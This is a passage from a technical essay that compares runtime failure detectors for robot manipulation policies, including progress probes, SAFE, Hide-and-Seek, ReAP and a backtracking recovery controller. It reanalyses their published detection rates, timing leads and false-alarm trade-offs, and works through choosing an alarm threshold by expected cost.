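where $T$ is the time of the first alarm and $H$ is the time limit. The first term is the false alarm rate, the second is the mean detection time, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. If time is a fraction of the longest run and $\lambda$ is 0.5, raising alarms 10% of a run earlier is worth five percentage points of false alarms. Lorden's criterion instead fixes the average time between false alarms and then minimises the delay.

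The formula does not penalize missed failures, because its second term covers only the failures that the monitor catches. With $\lambda = 1$, a monitor that catches 64% of failures, on average 60% of the way through the run, and has a 5% false alarm rate gets a total of 0.65. A useless monitor that raises an alarm at the start of a random 1% of runs scores far better, with a total of about 0.01. If each miss counts as an alarm at the end of the run, the totals become 0.79 and 1.00, and the first monitor correctly scores better.

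The 64%, 0.60 and 5% in this example are the published results for progress probes in simulation. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the probes to 300 successful demonstrations of six tasks and tested them on 300 failed and 300 successful runs. They compared the probes with two versions of the failure-trained detector *SAFE* and with Robometer, a large video model that estimates a robot's progress. The last column of the table counts each miss as 1.

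| Monitor | Failures caught by half the run | Failures caught by the end | Mean detection time, caught failures | Mean detection time, all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probes | 19% | 64% | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| *SAFE*, simpler version | 8% | 77% | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| *SAFE* with memory | 37% | 72% | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Robometer | 8% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 34% | 72% | 0.56 | 0.68 |

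*SAFE* with memory and the fine-tuned Robometer caught more failures than the probes and caught them earlier. But both were also trained on 300 failed runs, which the probes don't need.

The probes caught no failures in the first quarter of the run, probably because of how their score is calculated. The expected share at step $t$ is $1 - t/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average length of a successful run, so the score can't exceed $t/\mu$ unless the estimate exceeds 1. With a $\mu$ of 100 and a threshold of 0.3, no alarm is possible before step 30. A robot that is on schedule when it gets stuck also takes 30 steps to reach the threshold, no matter when that happens. Lowering the threshold shortens this delay but also causes alarms on healthy runs that are slightly slow.

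The probes were also better at identifying failed runs than at finding the moment of failure. The area under the ROC curve was 0.909 for separating failed runs from successful ones, but 0.788 for separating the steps after a failure from normal steps. Bhardwaj and colleagues marked the start of each failure by hand for the second test. They could have measured detection delay from those marks, but they published detection times measured from the start of the run.

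Some failures don't slow the robot. An arm pouring coffee beans, for example, can spill a few and still finish on time. On this task, with a real arm, the area for single steps was 0.26, which is worse than guessing, but the probes scored 0.84 when they had trained only on other tasks. Neither figure is very reliable, because each task had only 20 test runs.

### Measuring from the start of the failure

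Park and colleagues designed Hide-and-Seek to find the failing part of a run without anyone marking it. Like *SAFE*, it trains on successful and failed runs with one label per run, but it only requires a failed run to have at least one step that looks worse than anything in a successful run. For each pair of runs, the training loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{failed}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{successful}}\big),$$

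where $s_t$ is the score and $m$ is a margin. With a margin of 1 and highest scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the loss is 0.4, and training pushes the two scores further apart.

A second loss treats the sharpest rise in a failed run's score as the start of the failure and requires the average score after that point to exceed the average before it. For OpenVLA's failures, the sharpest rise came on average 0.417 of the way through the run. The multimodal model GPT-5.2, given the recordings, estimated the average start at 0.401.

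To measure timing, Park and colleagues subtracted the alarm time for each detected failure from the start time the model had annotated, then divided by the length of the run. They call the average a detection lag, but "lead" describes it better because a positive value means the alarm came early. On the LIBERO-10 tasks, Hide-and-Seek's mean lead for OpenVLA was 0.042 of a run on familiar tasks and 0.019 on new ones. For π0, the leads were 0.078 and 0.052. The simpler version of *SAFE* raised its alarms an average of 0.272 of a run late on OpenVLA's new tasks.

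The mean lead can be small even when most alarms are far from the start of the failure. For example, if one alarm is 0.30 early and another is 0.26 late, their mean lead is 0.02. The first could be a false alarm in a run that happened to fail later, and the second might come too late to help.

Chance alone can produce a positive lead. Suppose that ordinary behaviour triggers a monitor in 20% of full-length runs, at a constant rate, and that failures begin 40% of the way through. The share of failed runs with an accidental alarm before the failure is

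$$1 - 0.8^{0.4} \approx 0.085,$$

and these alarms come 0.2 of a run early on average. Even if every other alarm came exactly at the start of the failure, the mean lead would be $0.085 \times 0.2 = 0.017$. The figures in this example are close to those for OpenVLA, since Park and colleagues set their thresholds for false alarm rates of 15% to 25%. Chance could therefore explain nearly all of the 0.019 lead on new tasks. For π0, whose failures began later, the same calculation gives about 0.024, which is well below the published leads. But the lead on π0's new tasks had a standard deviation of 0.093 across three random seeds, so it is uncertain too.

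The annotations add another error. Park and colleagues showed four machine learning researchers 76 failed runs with the model's mark on each, and the researchers agreed with the mark in 90.7% of their ratings. This is good evidence that the marks are roughly right, but the researchers could already see each mark when they judged it, and could have accepted small offsets. In a 500-step run, a lead of 0.019 is less than ten steps, which may be an offset they would have accepted.

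### Looking ahead

Liu and colleagues designed the monitor ReAP to raise alarms earlier by predicting the effects of the robot's next actions. It has two parts, both trained on successful and failed runs. A detector scores the current camera images. A predictor uses the same images and the planned actions to estimate the detector's internal summary of the scene after those actions, then scores that estimate. ReAP raises an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold.

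Liu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B to mark the start of each failure. The model processed one frame in every 25 to make a first estimate, then one in every three around that estimate. The table gives results on LIBERO-10, averaged over target false alarm rates from 5% to 25%. The actual false alarm rates are calculated from the published balanced accuracies and detection counts.

| Monitor | OpenVLA: failures caught, of 75 | Mean lead | False alarm rate | π0: failures caught, of 60 | Mean lead | False alarm rate |
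|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 49.9 | −0.138 | 24% | 50.3 | −0.044 | 9% |
| *SAFE*, simpler version | 36.7 | −0.050 | 12% | 50.6 | −0.019 | 11% |
| *SAFE* with memory | 12.3 | +0.100 | 11% | 54.0 | −0.057 | 16% |
| Diff-DAgger | not applicable | | | 59.4 | +0.120 | 93% |
| ReAP | 60.9 | +0.081 | 27% | 46.6 | +0.045 | 5% |

The two longest leads in the table are misleading. Diff-DAgger flagged nearly every π0 run, so its alarms would inevitably come early. *SAFE* with memory had a mean lead of 0.100 on OpenVLA, but it caught only about 12 of the 75 failures, and the mean excludes the other 63. If OpenVLA's failures began at 0.40 of the run, as in Park and colleagues' study, and each miss counted as an alarm at the end of the run, the mean lead would be −0.49 for *SAFE* with memory and −0.05 for ReAP.

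ReAP's result for π0 is more convincing than its result for OpenVLA. On π0 it had a positive lead with few false alarms, although it caught fewer failures than the other monitors. On OpenVLA it flagged 27% of successful runs, and by the same calculation as before, accidental alarms could account for about 0.03 of its 0.081 lead.

Whether prediction makes the alarms earlier is also doubtful. If it did, predicting further ahead should bring them forward, but it didn't when Liu and colleagues varied the number of steps with π0. The mean detection time was 0.464 of the run when predicting one step ahead, 0.461 at ten steps and 0.479 at 30.

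The training labels had a much larger effect. When every step of a failed run was labelled a failure, the detector had a mean detection time of 0.946 on OpenVLA. When the label instead rose steadily from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at the end, the mean detection time fell to 0.450 and balanced accuracy rose from 0.669 to 0.744. The same change made the simpler version of *SAFE* faster but less accurate. Its balanced time-weighted accuracy, which rewards early alarms, rose from 0.498 to 0.622, while its balanced accuracy fell from 0.797 to 0.687.

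Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP on a real two-armed robot, but its alarms did not change what the robot did. An early alarm gives a person or a controller more time to intervene, but these tests can't show whether the extra time would have prevented any failures.

### The price of catching more failures

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) let the alarm trigger a response and counted how many more runs succeeded. Its detector is a small network that uses the policy's internal features to estimate the probability that the current run will fail. For π0.5, the detector was trained on frames from 14,000 simulated runs, of which 676 failed. Each frame got the label of its whole run, and successes and failures were equally common in the training sample. The detector depends on recorded failures, unlike a monitor built from fault-free runs.

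Before using it to control the robot, Landeg and Tambe tested it on 2,772 recorded runs that included 135 failures. With a threshold of 0.99, it caught 80% of the failures and flagged 2.0% of the successful runs. With a threshold of 0.90, it caught 96% and flagged 6.1%. In numbers of runs, the trade-off looks like this:

| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
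|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 108 | 27 | 53 | 67% |
| 0.90 | 130 | 5 | 161 | 45% |

The lower threshold catches about 22 more failures and raises about 108 more false alarms, or about five for each extra failure caught. Whether it is worth using depends on what happens after an alarm. These figures come from a sample of frames in each run, and a monitor that checks more often would probably raise more alarms, both correct and false.

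A threshold of 0.90 sounds strict, but the detector's outputs are too high for everyday use because half of its training sample came from failed runs. If its probabilities are accurate for that sample, an output of 0.90 means odds of nine to one. In the original 14,000 runs, successes outnumbered failures by about 20 to one, which reduces the odds to about 0.46 to one, or a probability of about 31%. An output of 0.99 corresponds to about 83%. (These figures are approximate, because failed runs last longer and contribute more frames.)

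### Letting the robot try again

When the estimated probability exceeds the threshold, Landeg and Tambe's controller pauses the policy, moves the arm back along its recent path, and then resumes the policy unchanged. The controller retraces the arm's actual movements rather than the commanded ones, because a command to push through a table, for example, may not have moved the arm. It also reverses the gripper commands, so going back past a grasp opens the gripper. It doesn't put displaced objects back, which would be a manipulation task in itself.

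The main tests used LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks, with 2,500 runs for each policy. Landeg and Tambe chose the controller's settings using three of the five random seeds. The last column uses only the other two seeds, so it is the fairest measure of the gain.

| Policy | Success without recovery | Success with recovery | Gain, all seeds | Gain, seeds not used to choose settings |
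|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 7.4 points | 7.2 points |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 7.1 points | 7.4 points |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |

The gains for SmolVLA and π0-FAST held up on the new seeds, but the gain for π0.5 shrank by more than half. Extra time doesn't explain the improvement, because runs with and without recovery had the same time limit and moving back used part of it. All of these results come from simulation.

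The π0-FAST result also shows that a monitor can be useful despite frequent false alarms. The controller intervened in 33.7% of π0-FAST's runs, but only 14.7% of runs fail without it. The detector had no influence on a run before its first alarm, so at least 19% of runs, more than half of those interrupted, would probably have succeeded anyway. The success rate still rose by seven percentage points. As with the drone that recomputes suspect values, false alarms are tolerable when responding to them has little downside.

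Even this mild response can lower the success rate. With π0.5 and a threshold of 0.90, one version of the controller moved back for up to 150 steps, until the estimated probability fell. The success rate dropped by 1.9 percentage points, or about 48 runs in 2,500. Moving back a fixed 50 steps at the same threshold raised it by 0.8 points. Landeg and Tambe suggest that frequent long retreats used up too much of the time limit, though they did not test this separately.

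The best threshold also differed between policies. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.90 increased the gain for π0-FAST from 2.2 to 7.1 points. π0.5 with the fixed retreat gained most at 0.99, although the differences between thresholds were small compared with their uncertainty. Catching more failures in a recorded test therefore doesn't guarantee more successful runs.

Detector scores can also guide a policy without an alarm. Park and colleagues had π0 propose several plans and carry out the one that Hide-and-Seek scored as least likely to fail. The success rate on their test tasks rose from 83.4% to 87.4%. This method needs no threshold, but the policy has to generate several plans at each decision.

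### Runs rescued and runs broken

Landeg and Tambe use a simple equation to explain when recovery pays. Let $F$ and $S$ be the shares of runs that fail and succeed without any intervention. If the response rescues a fraction $c$ of the failures and breaks a fraction $b$ of the successes, the success rate changes by

$$cF - bS.$$

Responding to alarms raises the success rate when $b/c < F/S$, where $b$ is the fraction of successes that the response breaks, $c$ is the fraction of failures that it rescues, and $F$ and $S$ are the policy's failure and success rates without it. As a policy improves, $F/S$ falls, so responses to false alarms must do less harm. SmolVLA fails in 39% of its LIBERO-Long runs, which makes $F/S$ 0.64. A response that rescues 30% of those failures can break up to 19% of the successes before it does more harm than good. On LIBERO-Object, a set of shorter tasks, π0.5 succeeds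 in 99.2% of runs, so the same response can break only 0.24% of the successes. Breaking 1% would outweigh the benefit of rescuing every failure.

A change in the overall success rate can't determine $b$ and $c$ separately. The 1.6-point gain for π0.5 could mean that recovery rescued 30% of failures and broke no successes, or that it rescued half of the failures and broke 1.1% of the successes. An engineer would want to know which, because raising the threshold might improve the second result but could not improve the first.

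In a simulator, the engineer can find out by saving the complete state at the moment of the alarm. One copy of the run continues without intervention, and another starts from the same state with the response switched on. The comparison has four possible outcomes, illustrated here with 100 invented alarms:

| | Succeeds with the response | Fails with the response |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without it | 30 | 10 (broken) |
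| Fails without it | 25 (rescued) | 35 |

Responding to the alarms raises the number of successful runs from 40 to 55. It saves 25 runs that would have failed and causes ten to fail that would have succeeded. The other 65 alarms make no difference to the outcome, although 35 of them correctly predict failure. In total, 60 of the 100 alarms are correct, but responding helps in only 25 cases.

Many policies choose their actions partly at random, so a single pair of runs may differ by luck. The engineer can repeat both versions from each saved state and compare their success rates. With 20 repeats of each, the standard error of the difference at one state can still be 16 percentage points. The average difference over many alarms is much more reliable than the difference at any one alarm.

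The same comparison can measure how quickly the chance of a rescue declines after the alarm, if the engineer also saves the state 10 and 20 steps later and tries the response from each. Detecting a fault earlier is useful in practice only if that chance is higher at the earlier time. On a physical robot, the engineer cannot restore the state exactly, but resetting the objects by hand and comparing averages over many runs would give a rougher answer.

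### Choosing a threshold by cost

Once an operator has estimates of these effects, the threshold becomes a question of cost. Let $q$ be the share of runs that would fail without a response, and let $a$ and $d$ be the false alarm rate and the share of failures caught at a given threshold. Suppose that each interruption costs $K$, that each unit of delay after the start of a failure costs $r$, and that a missed failure costs $L$ more than one caught immediately. If $D$ is the average delay for the failures caught, the expected cost per run is

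$$K\big[(1-q)\,a + q\,d\big] \;+\; q\big[d\,r\,D + (1-d)\,L\big].$$

For each available threshold, the operator adds the loss from stopping the robot, whether the alarm is right or wrong, to the harm from late and missed alarms. The operator then picks the threshold with the lowest total.

Take the two thresholds from Landeg and Tambe's recorded test and a robot that fails in 5% of its runs. Assume that each interruption takes two minutes of a worker's time and that a missed failure wastes 30 minutes. Assume also that the average delay is 20 seconds at the strict threshold and 12 seconds at the loose one, and that each second of delay adds 0.1 minutes of cleaning up. (Landeg and Tambe don't report these costs or delays.) For 1,000 runs, the costs in minutes are:

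| Threshold | Interruptions | Delay | Missed failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 59 × 2 = 118 | 40 × 2 = 80 | 10 × 30 = 300 | 498 |
| 0.90 | 106 × 2 = 212 | 48 × 1.2 = 58 | 2 × 30 = 60 | 330 |

The loose threshold saves 168 minutes, despite causing about three times as many false alarms. If the robot fails in only 0.5% of its runs, the strict threshold is better, with a total of 86 minutes against 143 for the loose one. The totals are equal when about 1.6% of runs fail.

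The harm attributed to a miss should include only what an alarm could have prevented. If responding to an alarm works half the time, so that a miss loses 15 avoidable minutes instead of 30, the break-even failure rate rises from 1.6% to 3.1%. If false alarms sometimes break healthy runs, the harm attributed to them should include that damage, which further favours the strict threshold.
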